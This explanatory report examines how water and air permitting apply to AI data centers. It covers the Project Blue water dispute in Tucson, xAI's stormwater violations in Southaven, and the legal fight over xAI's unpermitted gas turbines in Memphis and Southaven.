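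Cooling Project Blue entirely by evaporation would take about 3,000 acre-feet of water a year at full load. (An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot and is about 326,000 gallons.) The project's power agreement calls for 286 megawatts by May 2028, according to Real Estate Daily News. At full load, a site of that size produces about 6.9 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day. Evaporation takes about 1.5 liters of water to remove one kilowatt-hour, so removing all the heat this way would take about 10 million liters, or 2.7 million gallons, a day. Real evaporative systems often use less because outside air removes some of the heat in cool weather.

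The developer, Beale Infrastructure, expects its air-cooled design to use 15,000 to 20,000 gallons of water a day for kitchens, bathrooms and safety equipment, the Arizona Daily Star reported. Beale compares this to the water use of two or three sit-down restaurants. Filling the cooling loop would take another one to three million gallons, and manufacturers recommend replacing that water every five to 10 years. The following table compares these amounts with the original plan, for which City of Tucson's *Project Blue* gives a combined figure for two sites at full size.

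| Case | Gallons per day | Acre-feet per year |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporation removes all heat from 286 megawatts | 2.7 million | About 3,000 |
| Original plan, two sites at full size | 1.7 million | 1,910 |
| Most that the new wells may pump | 86,000 | 96.5 |
| Beale's estimate for the air-cooled design | 15,000–20,000 | 17–22 |

A developer that needs this little water no longer needs a large supply agreement with a city. It may not need an industrial discharge permit either, since a sealed loop has nothing to drain from day to day. But it usually needs more electricity and more expensive equipment. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, found the same trade-off at power stations in *Advanced Cooling Options for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013). How much more a data center needs depends on the climate and on how warm a liquid its chips can tolerate. If air cooling took an extra 5% of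 Project Blue's 286 megawatts, for example, that would be about 14 megawatts. Beale says the redesign won't increase the power it ultimately requests from the utility. If so, any extra electricity for cooling would leave less for the computers.

Air cooling also moves some of the water use to power plants. Hager (2026) reports in *Arizona data centers drive up water demand* that AI data centers around Phoenix use relatively little water on site, but generating their electricity takes a lot of it. Utilities don't have to report much about this use. A city that refuses water to a data center may therefore reduce demand on its own water system while a power plant in another district uses more.

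### Tucson's refusal of Project Blue

The Project Blue site covers 290 acres of desert southeast of Tucson, outside the city limits. In June 2025 the Pima County supervisors approved the rezoning and agreed to sell the county-owned land to Beale, on condition that Tucson annexed it, which would have brought city water to the site. A 2023 county memo named Amazon Web Services as the company behind the project, though Amazon said it had no commitment to develop it.

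City staff had negotiated terms for the water. The project would have cooled its first phase with drinking water for less than two years, then switched to reclaimed water, which is mainly treated sewage. Beale would have paid for more than $100 million of new pipes and other works. It would also have had to replace every gallon used or pay a charge of about $750 per acre-foot. The draft agreement capped the supply to each site and allowed Tucson to shut it off for non-compliance. At full size, the two sites would have used about 6% of the city's reclaimed water.

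These terms didn't persuade the public, and the council voted unanimously against annexation in August 2025. Later that month, city spokesperson Lane Mandle confirmed that the project would get no water service without annexation. Beale argued that it could waive the annexation condition in the land sale, according to KGUN 9's *Project Blue plans to go ahead on original site*. It then bought the land, and in September it announced the switch to air cooling. Beale Infrastructure (2025) stated that the new design would use no water for industrial purposes.

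County supervisor Matt Heinz, who backed the project, called the low water use "a really big first step." Opponents still objected. Florence Johnson, who protested at a supervisors' meeting, told AZ Luminaria that even with air cooling, "It's going to cost us a lot in power." Beale has promised that the project won't raise other customers' rates. State utility regulators approved the project's power agreement 4–1 in December 2025 (Axios, *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County*, 2025). Amazon left the project late that year, and Beale began looking for other partners, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

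Beale still needed some water, and its new agreement with the county required it to secure rights through the state's water department. Arizona's 1980 groundwater law restricts new pumping around Tucson but preserves rights from before the restrictions, and some of these can be sold apart from the land. Bobcat Tucson Water, a company that held such rights, applied to use them at two new wells on the site. The department had to check that the rights were valid and the wells wouldn't harm existing ones. Kathleen Ferris, a water researcher at Arizona State University, told This Is Tucson that under the state's standard, a new well can't lower the water in a neighboring well by more than 10 feet over five years unless the owner deals with the harm. The department found no such problem and approved the permits in January 2026. It had no authority to consider whether a data center was a good use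 of the water.

The city briefly interrupted the work. In April 2026 it discovered that Beale's contractor, Ames Construction, had obtained a temporary meter and used two acre-feet of city drinking water to control dust. Tucson Water revoked the meter on April 24, and city manager Tim Thomure demanded that Beale replace the water, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson pulls water access from Project Blue data center*. Beale replied that the city had issued the permit in the normal way.

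The county then cited Ames for poor dust control on May 8 and 11 and threatened fines of up to $10,000 a day. Ames blamed the loss of the meter. Beale paused site work while the contractor looked for another water source. In July, a Tucson recycling and green-waste business also stopped selling water to the crews after public backlash (Cree, 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*). Cutting off the small construction supply affected the work more immediately than withholding the permanent one, because the contractor couldn't lawfully move dry earth without wetting it.

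By December 2026, crews had cleared land and drilled the wells. Beale said the first phase could be complete by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). The city had earlier expected operations as soon as 2027. The loss of Amazon and the redesign may both have contributed to the delay, so it is hard to say how much of it the refusal caused.

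Tucson's refusal greatly reduced the project's water use. Even at their permitted limit, the wells will take about 5% of the amount in the original plan for two sites. But the project will now use groundwater instead of treated sewage, and the city has given up the replacement charge and the power to shut off the supply. This is probably still a good result for residents who mainly wanted to save water, but not for those who wanted no data center, since the project is going ahead.

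Local governments can also regulate cooling through zoning, whoever supplies the water. In September 2026, Pima County was considering requirements for data centers' cooling systems, with a decision due in December (Cree, 2026, *Pima County ponders tougher data center rules*).

### Construction without stormwater permits in Southaven

Mississippi's water dispute with xAI is about runoff, and the state is enforcing a permit requirement after construction has begun. Early in 2026, xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech asked the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) for permits to build at its growing complex in Southaven, where its gas turbines are the subject of a federal lawsuit. At a meeting in July, the agency learned that construction had started without the permits, and inspectors confirmed this on a visit the next day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven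 Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026).

The agency issued two notices of violation on August 10 and released details in November. The notices concern construction stormwater permits at two sites, with about 30 acres disturbed in total. One is a former training facility beside Horn Lake Creek, where inspectors found no storm drain protection and a lack of dust control. The other is the site of MACROHARDRR, a planned $20 billion data center. Work there appeared to have begun around the start of 2026, although the property's last stormwater permit had expired in 2023.

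Each notice carries a maximum penalty of $25,000 for every day that construction continues without the permit. In an October 22 securities filing, the company said the total could reach $6.1 million and that it was negotiating a single settlement with the agency. That total equals 244 days at the maximum rate, or about four months at each site if penalties accrue separately at each. MDEQ declined to confirm the company's figure.

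It is unclear whether work stopped after the notices. A notice of violation does not order a builder to stop, and a builder facing a daily fine can decide to keep working and pay it. By Thomas's estimate of AI data-center revenue, a one-gigawatt site would earn $6.1 million in about five hours, so a penalty of this size gives a company in a hurry little reason to wait for a permit.

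## How air permits govern on-site power plants

The maximum federal fine for a missing air permit is $124,426 a day, according to the NAACP's complaint against xAI. That is about five times Mississippi's maximum for a missing stormwater permit. An air permit is also much harder to get. A large gas plant needs pollution controls, computer modeling and a public hearing before construction, and the process can take well over a year.

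### Air standards and the size of the plant

The EPA sets national limits on six common air pollutants and designates each area of the country as meeting or failing each limit. The main concern with gas turbines is nitrogen oxides, which form when combustion heats air. These gases irritate the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles, which have their own limits.

Each state's implementation plan must include a permit program for new stationary sources, such as factories and power plants. In Mississippi, the builder of a new source of any size needs a construction permit unless one of 15 exemptions applies, such as those for recreational heaters and cooking equipment in food shops. According to the EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), states have wide freedom in how they handle minor sources. They can, for example, use general permits,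 as they do for construction stormwater.

A major source needs a stricter permit. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a source is usually major if it has the potential to emit at least 250 tons a year of any one pollutant. The threshold is 100 tons for some listed industries, including large steam-electric plants that burn fossil fuel. A simple gas turbine uses no steam, so the 250-ton threshold applies. A more efficient plant that also makes steam from its exhaust heat can be subject to the 100-ton threshold.

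A plant's potential to emit is the most it could release in a year running at full capacity for all 8,760 hours, reduced only by enforceable limits. Plans to run the turbines less often don't lower the figure, and neither does pollution equipment the company could legally switch off. Units under common control on adjoining land generally count together, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting one power plant among subsidiaries.

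### What a major source must do before construction

In an area that meets the federal air standards, a major source needs a Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) permit. Congress created the program in 1977 to stop clean areas from becoming as polluted as the standards allow. The U.S. Code normally requires the developer to monitor the air for a year before applying, although the state can accept a shorter period if that is enough for a full analysis.

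The developer then models the plant's effect on the air, combining the emission rate and stack height with weather records to estimate pollutant concentrations at many points around the site. The developer has to show that the plant won't cause or contribute to a breach of the federal standards. For certain pollutants, the plant must also stay within the "increment", the amount by which pollution in a clean area may rise. Earlier plants use up part of the increment, which may leave less for later ones in the same area.

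The permit must also impose the best available control technology, or BACT. Despite its name, BACT is an emission limit rather than a particular machine. The agency decides case by case how far the plant can reduce each pollutant, considering energy use, cost and other environmental effects. It can't set a limit weaker than the federal performance standard for that type of equipment. Because the agency must weigh costs, two similar plants can receive different limits, and developers and objectors often argue over them.

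Before deciding, the agency must take public comments and hold a hearing, where people can discuss the plant's emissions and alternatives to it, such as grid power or fuel cells. The agency must grant or refuse the permit within a year of receiving a complete application, but that year doesn't start while the agency is still asking for missing information. If the agency misses the deadline, the permit isn't automatically approved, and the developer has to sue to force a decision. In 2011 a federal judge ordered the EPA to decide on a gas plant in Avenal, California, more than three years after the application was complete.

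Areas that fail an air standard have a stricter permit program for that pollutant. The threshold for a major source can be much lower, down to 10 tons a year in the areas with the worst ozone. The plant must meet the lowest achievable emission rate, which allows much less consideration of cost than BACT does. The EPA's example for a new turbine is a nitrogen oxide limit below 5 parts per million. The developer must also offset the plant's new emissions with reductions at other sources. If nobody nearby has reductions to sell, the developer may be unable to build a major plant.

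An area's official designation determines which permit program applies, even if recent measurements contradict it. DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, is designated as meeting the ozone standard, so a major source there needs a PSD permit. The NAACP cites several years of monitoring that show ozone above the limit. Mississippi's plan requires a new major source to obtain offsets where ozone exceeds the limit, even if the area is designated as meeting it.

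### How the Southaven turbines add up

The NAACP's complaint lists 27 turbines at Southaven with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts. Their potential nitrogen oxide emissions are estimated in the complaint at about 1,700 tons a year, or an average of 63 tons each. At that average, three turbines would stay under the 250-ton threshold, but four would emit 252 tons. All 27 could emit almost seven times the threshold.

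The turbines differ, however, in how they control nitrogen oxides. Fourteen of them, at 13 megawatts each, have selective catalytic reduction, which adds ammonia to the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst to turn most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The other 13 turbines are larger and only inject water to cool the flame. According to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), xAI or its consultant reported nitrogen oxide levels to the state of 25 parts per million for most of the larger turbines and 2 parts per million for the type with catalysts.

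These rates allow a rough estimate of each group's share, if all the turbines use similar amounts of fuel per megawatt-hour. The 13 turbines without catalysts total 313 megawatts, and 313 × 25 is 7,825. The 14 with catalysts total 182 megawatts, and 182 × 2 is 364. The first group would therefore produce about 96% of the emissions. That is 125 tons per turbine, compared with about 5 tons for each of the others. Reaching the threshold would take two turbines without catalysts, or more than 40 with them.

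According to the complaint, BACT-level controls could cut these emissions by about 90% or more at the turbines that lack catalysts. A 90% cut would bring the plant's total to about 240 tons, just under the threshold. The plant would still be a major source of carbon monoxide, at about 580 tons, unless it controlled that too. Its estimated 19 tons of formaldehyde would also exceed the separate 10-ton threshold for any single hazardous pollutant, which triggers further control requirements.

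Under the legal definition, these reductions count only if they are enforceable. No permit requires xAI to run the 14 existing catalysts, so a strict calculation would leave them out and give a figure above 1,700 tons.

The complaint and the notice also describe two plants for which xAI's subsidiaries did obtain permits.

| Plant | Turbines | Nitrogen oxides, tons per year | Average per turbine |
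|---|---|---|---|
| Southaven, turbines without permits | 27 | About 1,700 (estimated potential) | 63 |
| Southaven, permitted permanent plant | 41 | 423 (permit limit) | 10 |
| Colossus 1, permitted turbines | 15 | 87 (permit limit) | 6 |

The permanent Southaven plant would have a capacity of 1,200 megawatts, more than twice that of the 27 turbines, but only a quarter of their potential emissions. It would still be a major source. A permit at this scale therefore doesn't necessarily prevent a gigawatt-sized gas plant, but it can cut the plant's potential emissions per megawatt to about a tenth of the turbines'.

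### Why developers try to stay below the threshold

A plant that would be a major source at full output can become a "synthetic minor" source if its owner accepts enforceable limits on emissions or running time. xAI's subsidiary took this route for the Colossus 1 turbines, and in its application it calculated formaldehyde emissions of 9.5 tons a year, just under the 10-ton threshold.

Developers seek synthetic minor status mainly to save time. It avoids the PSD program's year of monitoring, its BACT review and much of its modeling, though states can require some of this for minor sources as well. In January 2026, the EPA also exempted turbines that aren't part of a major source from needing a federal operating permit.

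This can be a reasonable exchange for the public, because the plant has to install good controls to qualify. But the agency has less time and information to examine the site, and the result depends on whether anyone checks that the plant stays within its limits. The approach also restricts how many turbines a developer can install. At about 6 tons of nitrogen oxides each, roughly 40 turbines like those at Colossus 1 would fit under 250 tons, but limits on other pollutants may stop the developer much earlier.

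### Backup diesel generators

Even data centers on the public grid need air permits for their backup generators, which are usually diesel engines. The EPA's web page on data centers lists federal performance and hazardous-pollutant standards that apply to stationary engines. Under these rules, an emergency engine can run for as long as a power failure lasts, but only 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance.

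Limits on running hours make a large difference to the permit. Suppose a campus has 45 generators, as Vantage plans in Port Washington, each producing 3 megawatts. The federal limit for large emergency engines is 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel combined per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the generators would emit almost one ton for every hour they all ran. The EPA usually assumes that emergency generators run 500 hours a year, which gives about 476 tons and makes the site a major source. A permit that capped each engine at 100 hours a year would reduce this to about 95 tons.

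Such a cap barely affects the developer if the grid is reliable. It becomes a restriction if the developer wants to run the generators regularly while waiting for a grid connection, and it is unworkable for turbines that have to power the computers all year.

### The mobile-source exemption

The Clean Air Act treats vehicles and other mobile engines separately from stationary sources. The manufacturer of a mobile engine certifies that the design meets federal emission standards, and the user doesn't need a construction permit. If trailer-mounted turbines belonged in this category, a developer could bring in any number of them without PSD review.

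xAI took this position at Southaven. In an email to Mississippi's environmental agency on July 25, 2025, the company accepted that its permanent plant would need permits but described the use of portable turbines in the meantime as "allowed". The agency agreed four days later, on two conditions. Each turbine had to stay attached to a portable unit such as a flatbed trailer, and the company had to intend to keep it on the site for less than 12 months. The agency relied on the exemption for "mobile sources" in the state's permit rules. Officials in Memphis had spoken of "nonroad engines" when they considered xAI's earlier turbines.

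The 12-month limit comes from the federal definition of a nonroad engine in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules. An engine can qualify as nonroad if it can be moved from place to place, and wheels or a trailer are evidence that it can. It loses that status if it stays at one location for more than 12 consecutive months, and an engine that is going to stay that long loses it on the day it arrives. When an operator replaces an engine with another that does the same job, the time both spend there is added together.

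But the same regulation excludes any engine already subject to a federal performance standard for stationary sources, except certain voluntarily certified engines. Such a standard has applied to gas turbines for decades. It covers turbines above a fairly low size, which all 27 at Southaven exceed. It defines a turbine as stationary if it doesn't propel itself and isn't meant to move while it works, and expressly allows it to be mounted on a vehicle for portability. On the objectors' reading, a trailer-mounted turbine is therefore a stationary source from its first day, and the 12-month limit is irrelevant.

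The statute is slightly less clear. The U.S. Code's definition of a nonroad engine has two conditions, that the engine doesn't power a motor vehicle and that the stationary standards don't cover it, but it joins them with "or". Read literally, this might let a turbine qualify by meeting either condition. The EPA's regulation requires both, which is more sensible because the literal reading would make almost every stationary engine a nonroad engine.

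The exemption is easier to defend as policy. Companies can already bring in portable diesel or gas piston engines for up to 12 months as nonroad engines. Turbines generally pollute less than piston engines of the same output, and the EPA has called the lack of special treatment for temporary turbines anomalous. Getting a permit can also take longer than the emergency that created the need for power. But portable piston engines have to meet mobile-source emission standards, and the EPA has never written any for these turbines. The exemption would therefore leave the turbines without federal limits for either stationary or mobile sources.

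Mississippi can argue that its officials know best what "mobile sources" means in their own rules, but a federal court can interpret a state plan independently once the EPA has approved it. The NAACP argues that the state has no power to excuse a stationary source from the plan, which contains no exemption for temporary use. It also points out that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Their size makes "mobile" an odd description, but it isn't decisive, because a very large machine can still be transportable. The existing performance standard for turbines is much stronger evidence against the exemption.

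### The January 2026 turbine rule

On January 15, 2026, the EPA published revised performance standards for gas turbines. In the preamble, it repeated that a turbine mounted on a trailer can still count as stationary. It also rejected many industry commenters' request to exempt temporary turbines from the standards entirely, because no mobile-source standards would have applied to them instead.

The agency instead created a category of temporary turbines with lighter requirements. A small or medium turbine can qualify for up to 24 months at one location. It must meet a nitrogen oxide limit of 25 parts per million when it burns natural gas, and the operator mainly has to keep the manufacturer's certificate and test the turbine every five years. Moving the turbine around the site or replacing it with another temporary one doesn't restart the 24 months. If it stays longer, the normal standards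 apply to its whole time there, including the first two years.

The technology news site Tom's Hardware reported that the rule now requires permits for portable turbines. This overstates the change, because the EPA already regarded these turbines as stationary before 2026. The performance standard is also separate from the permit. A group of turbines can meet the 25-parts-per-million limit and still be a major source, as the Southaven figures show, and BACT might set a far stricter limit for that group.

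The 24-month period does help developers with PSD permits, because regulators can leave temporary emissions out of the modeling that tests whether a plant would breach air standards. But the EPA still said temporary turbines could be part of a major source that needs a permit. That is hard to reconcile with a general permit exemption for turbines on trailers.

In June 2026 the Justice Department asked a judge to dismiss the NAACP's case, arguing that the EPA had used its enforcement discretion to reject the group's theory. The law firm Greenberg Traurig distinguishes between declining to punish a violation and deciding that the law requires no permit. Agencies have broad discretion over whether to punish a violation, but opponents might be able to challenge a decision that no permit is required if the EPA made it formally enough. The firm also expects that the parties may dispute whether,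 or how far, the January rule on performance standards affects PSD permits.

The EPA may still change the rules for future turbines. The January rule excludes turbines that qualify as nonroad engines and meet mobile-source standards, but the exclusion takes effect only if the EPA adopts such standards. Clark Hill, another law firm, notes that these turbines would then not need preconstruction permits. Local and state agencies would lose their main power over temporary gas plants. Some commenters warned the EPA about the pollution that could result from running many of these turbines together at one site, as xAI has done.

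### Acting against turbines without permits

Government agencies and private groups can act against a plant that runs without the required permit in several ways. In the first four cases below, they must show that the plant is a stationary source, that no exemption covers it and that it lacks the permit. For a PSD violation, they must also show that its potential emissions exceed the threshold.

| Tool | Who can use it | Anything else to prove | Possible result |
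|---|---|---|---|
| State order | State or local air agency | Depends on state law | Order to stop or get a permit, and fines |
| EPA order | EPA | Nothing further | Order to comply within a year, or to stop construction |
| Federal lawsuit | Justice Department for the EPA | Nothing further for penalties; grounds for a court order | Court order and up to $124,426 per day for each violation |
| Citizen suit | A person or group affected | Actual or threatened harm that the court can remedy | Same as a federal lawsuit |
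| Emergency action under section 303 | EPA | Imminent and substantial danger to health, welfare or the environment; no permit violation needed | Immediate halt |

A state agency is usually the quickest to act because it knows the site and handles the permits. If it has told the developer in writing that no permit is necessary, it would first have to reverse that position. The EPA can act without the state's agreement, but before acting on a breach of a state plan, it must notify the state and the company and wait 30 days.

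Congress allowed citizen suits partly for cases in which neither the EPA nor the state acts. For most violations, plaintiffs must give the company, the state and the EPA 60 days' notice. The NAACP sent its notice on February 13, 2026 and sued 60 days later, on April 14. A claim that someone is building a major source without a PSD permit requires no notice. If a suit does require notice, it can be blocked when the EPA or the state is already diligently pursuing its own court case over the same violation. To show harm, the NAACP describes members who live near the turbines, including a nurse less than a mile away who wears earplugs at night because of the noise.

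Winning a case can take years, so plaintiffs who want the turbines off sooner have to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the company from running them until the case is decided. They need to show that they will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. A company whose data center depends on the turbines can argue that stopping them would cause enormous losses, even though it created this dependence without a permit.

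The threat of a shutdown matters far more to a large AI developer than fines do. The maximum fine for one continuous violation is about $45 million a year, less than 1% of what Thomas estimates 495 megawatts could earn, and courts often impose less.

The emergency power in section 303 covers moving sources too, so it avoids the argument about mobile sources. The EPA can ask a court to order an immediate stop to the pollution. If a lawsuit would be too slow, it can issue its own order, which lasts up to 60 days unless the agency goes to court. In 2021 the EPA used this power to shut down the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands, which had sprayed oil droplets over nearby homes. The danger from a group of gas turbines is harder to prove, since their exhaust mixes with pollution from roads and other plants and mostly harms people gradually. Only the EPA can use this power, and it is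 unlikely to declare the turbines an emergency if it doesn't think they need a permit.

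## xAI's turbines in Memphis

The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, was the first agency that could have acted against xAI's turbines. It had the power to order plants without permits to shut down, but the turbines at Colossus 1 ran for about a year without permits. The department then approved 15 permanent turbines.

### How the turbines came to light

The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, announced the data center on June 5, 2024, after local officials had negotiated privately with xAI for months. xAI began installing gas turbines soon afterwards, and residents noticed them, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The center, whose lawyers represent the objectors, asked the county for its records. On August 1, a county attorney passed on the health department's reply that it had no permit applications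 for the address and no notes of any meeting about the project.

Four local groups and their lawyers sent the department a formal complaint on August 26, *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (Pearson, Adams, Cupples and colleagues, 2024). Using satellite images and observations from the property line, they counted at least 18 turbines. Four were 16-megawatt Solar Turbines SMT-130s, and the other 14 were reportedly 2.5-megawatt units, for a total of about 100 megawatts. Three more seemed to be on the site but not yet running.

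A source close to xAI had told a local newspaper that the company could run the turbines "by right for 364 days". The groups replied in their letter that the SMT-130s were too large for the nonroad exemption. The federal standards for stationary turbines apply above 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, and an SMT-130 burns about 155 million. The groups were less certain about the smaller turbines because nobody had confirmed the model, but they estimated that each burns about 25 million.

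### From 18 turbines to 35

In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Wittenberg (2025) reported in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* that the company had begun running turbines at the site six months earlier, none with pollution controls to limit smog.

The law center commissioned aerial photographs on April 9 that showed 35 turbines. The objectors put the turbines' combined capacity at about 420 megawatts. Days later, Mayor Paul Young said that only 15 were running. The center then arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, which showed more than 30 in operation.

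| Date | Turbines | Capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | At least 18 | About 100 MW | Satellite images and views from the property line |
| April 9, 2025 | 35 on site | About 420 MW | Aerial photographs |
| April 24, 2025 | More than 30 running | Not stated | Thermal images |
| Early July 2025 | 24 on site | Not stated | Aerial imaging |
| July 2, 2025 | 15 permitted | About 240 MW | County permit |
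| April 2026 | 12 requested | About 190 MW | County notice |

Hundreds of people attended the department's hearing on April 25, and every commenter opposed the permit. The department received more than 1,000 public comments in all, according to *Despite community concern, xAI gets air-emissions permit* (Hardiman, 2025). Shortly after the comment period closed, the Chamber said the project had reached "full operational capacity" and some of the temporary turbines would be removed, the Memphis Flyer reported.

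On June 17 the NAACP gave xAI 60 days' notice of a citizen suit. By then, county officials were also saying that the turbines did not need a permit for their first 364 days. Fortune (2025) reports that Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that more than 364 days had passed anyway. xAI maintained that its temporary generators complied with the law.

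### The July 2025 permit

The department issued the permit on July 2, about six months after xAI applied. The permit authorized 15 turbines with selective catalytic reduction, an exhaust treatment that some of the Southaven turbines also have, Tri-State Defender reported. It capped their nitrogen oxide emissions at 87 tons a year and was due to expire on January 2, 2027. xAI said the equipment would make the site "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country", according to the television station WREG.

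The August 2024 letter estimated that the first 18 turbines could emit about 130 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, using the manufacturer's guarantee for the 14 small units and another company's permit application for the four SMT-130s. The guarantee implies about 24 tons for the small turbines, which leaves about 27 tons for each SMT-130. The permitted turbines are also SMT-130s, but with the controls their cap works out at just under 6 tons each, so the permit cut each machine's potential emissions by nearly 80%.

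The Greater Memphis Chamber described the 15 turbines as "secondary emergency backup", but the permit let xAI run them around the clock. The permit did not put the site through the federal review for major sources of air pollution. The department also rejected requests to consider existing pollution from other industry in southwest Memphis. According to Memphis Flyer, it wrote that it had no legal basis to refuse or change an otherwise lawful permit because of cumulative effects on environmental justice.

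In the same replies to public comments, the department said it had not acted against the earlier turbines because it considered them nonroad engines, which need no permit. That classification also affected the new permit, because the department could treat Colossus 1 as a new minor source only if the earlier turbines did not count. The NAACP (2025) argued that the site was an existing polluter and needed a permit for a "major modification".

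The permit's 87 tons is far below the 250 tons at which a new plant of this kind needs a PSD permit, but an existing major source generally needs one for a change that adds 40 tons. If the 35 turbines emitted as much per megawatt as an SMT-130 without controls, their 420 megawatts would have emitted roughly 700 tons, which would have made Colossus 1 a major source already. xAI might still have claimed credit for removing the old turbines. The department never had to consider these questions because it had exempted the old turbines.

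### The appeal to the county board

On July 16, 2025, the NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green, a local environmental justice group, appealed to the Memphis and Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board, whose members the city and county mayors appoint. They asked the board to cancel the permit and declare that large turbines can't qualify as nonroad engines. They argued that the department's view would let companies install "any number of new polluting turbines at any time" without the department's approval, Tennessee Lookout (2025) reported.

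At the start of July, Belanger (2025) had reported in *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* that images still showed 24 turbines on the site. After the appeal, xAI told WREG that it had decommissioned all the temporary turbines. The company and the department then asked the board to dismiss the case.

The board heard them on December 15 in a seven-hour session and invited six members of the public from each side to speak. Nobody had handed in a comment card in favor of xAI, so the chairman called on people whose names the company had supplied, according to the Memphis Flyer.

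Daniel Van Snow, a lawyer for the company, told the board that the law on temporary turbines was "clear as mud". David Ayliffe, for the health department, also called the rules ambiguous but said that the EPA had told the department in several discussions that temporary turbines needed no permit. The objectors' lawyers replied that the turbines had been illegal and that the department should have delayed the permanent permit because of them. The Tri-State Defender reported that the board dismissed the appeal 6–1, with L. Yu Lin voting no.

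Accounts of the board's reasons differ. Both local papers presented the vote as a finding that the permit was lawful, but the law center says the board dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer make a practical difference to the parties. The temporary turbines had been removed, so the board had nothing to shut down, and according to Tri-State Defender their removal counted in xAI's favor. A dismissal for mootness does not decide whether the turbines had needed permits. Amanda Garcia, a senior attorney at the center, complained of "a dismissal without consideration of the law and merits".

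Mootness is a reasonable answer to the request to stop turbines that had already been removed, but a much weaker answer to the rest of the appeal. The 15 permanent turbines still depended on the disputed permit, and the department's policy still applied to the next company that brought in turbines on trailers. Courts often make an exception to mootness for disputes that are likely to recur but tend to end before a court can rule. Disputes over temporary turbines fit that description well, because this appeal took five months and a company that expects to lose can remove its turbines before the ruling.

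Some board members doubted the department's position. Hardiman (2025) reported in *While board finds xAI's air emissions permit valid* that the board was skeptical of the turbines and that a policy change might follow.

A month later the EPA published its new turbine rule and wrote that temporary turbines "have never been exempt from the regulations", as Memphis Flyer reported. The statement was about performance standards and did not overturn the county's decision, but it undermined the department's nonroad argument. It is also hard to reconcile with the advice the department said it had received. The objectors asked the board in a letter to correct the policy, according to the NAACP (2026). State representative Justin J. Pearson demanded the same of the department at a press conference.

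The permit has continued through the normal process. In April 2026 an xAI affiliate asked to convert it into an operating permit and to cut the number of turbines from 15 to 12. The Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* (2026) stated that the change did not require PSD review and that the department intended to approve it.

No court appears to have ruled on the Memphis turbines. The law center's timeline, which runs to May 2026, lists no court appeal of the board's decision or lawsuit over Colossus 1. The legal question has instead reached a federal court through the NAACP's suit over Southaven. A judge refused to dismiss that suit in October 2026, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*.

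### Effects on air quality

Memphis had a smog problem before xAI arrived. The federal limit for ozone is 0.070 parts per million, and regulators compare it with the fourth-highest daily reading of the year, averaged over three years. Pearson and colleagues pointed out that the area's fourth-highest reading was above 0.070 in 2021, 2022 and 2023. June 2023 alone had almost 20 days over the limit. The turbines can't have caused those readings, but by the letter's estimate the first 18 were the county's ninth-largest source of ozone-forming nitrogen oxides.

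There is little direct evidence of how the turbines affected air quality. The law center cites a study, reported by TIME magazine in August 2025, that used NASA satellite data to compare nitrogen dioxide before and after xAI's arrival. It found a 3% increase, with the highest peaks in late 2024. Satellites measure the gas through the whole depth of the atmosphere, so their readings poorly indicate what people breathe at street level. Weather and traffic can also easily change an average by 3%.

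xAI relied on a study by the city of Memphis, which found no dangerous levels of pollutants in Boxtown, Whitehaven or downtown. The city's contractor took its samples on two days in June 2025 and did not measure ozone. Two days of sampling can rule out a severe and constant problem near the monitors, but they provide little evidence about a year in which the number of turbines and the wind kept changing. xAI's lawyers also told the board that air quality had improved since the turbines arrived, citing the government website AirNow. AirNow's readings reflect all the pollution in the area, so they could improve even if the turbines made the air worse than it would otherwise have been.

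The same caution applies to the air-quality alert for sensitive groups on July 3, 2025, the day after the department granted the permit. Inside Climate News' *In South Memphis, Elon Musk's Colossus Operated Gas Turbines Without Appropriate Permits* reported the two events together, but a single smoggy day can't be traced to one plant. A better test would have required monitoring upwind and downwind of the site, starting before the first turbine ran. A permit application filed in advance would have given the department a reason to ask for those measurements.

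### Why the turbines kept running

Under the county's air code, the health officer must issue a notice when there is evidence of a violation, and can order the operator to stop if the violation continues. The department used this power in December 2021 to order the company Planter's Gin to stop operating immediately because it lacked a permit. The August 2024 letter cited that order and called for the same treatment of xAI, which Anderson later told Floodlight "never happened" (*'A different set of rules'*).

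The mayor publicly defended the project, and the Chamber credited the permit to Memphis's "business-friendly regulatory environment". Their support does not show that the department bent the law for xAI. If the department sincerely believed that the turbines were exempt, it would have seen no violation to act on. But that belief was convenient, and the department held to it for a year after objectors sent it the federal definition that contradicted it.

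The law center says xAI removed the temporary turbines after the NAACP's notice. The threat of a lawsuit may have hurried xAI, but the Chamber had announced the first removals weeks before the notice. According to Earthjustice, by the end of the summer Colossus 1 had its permitted turbines and power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies the region. xAI therefore gave up the temporary turbines at about the time it stopped needing them, and the data center kept running throughout.

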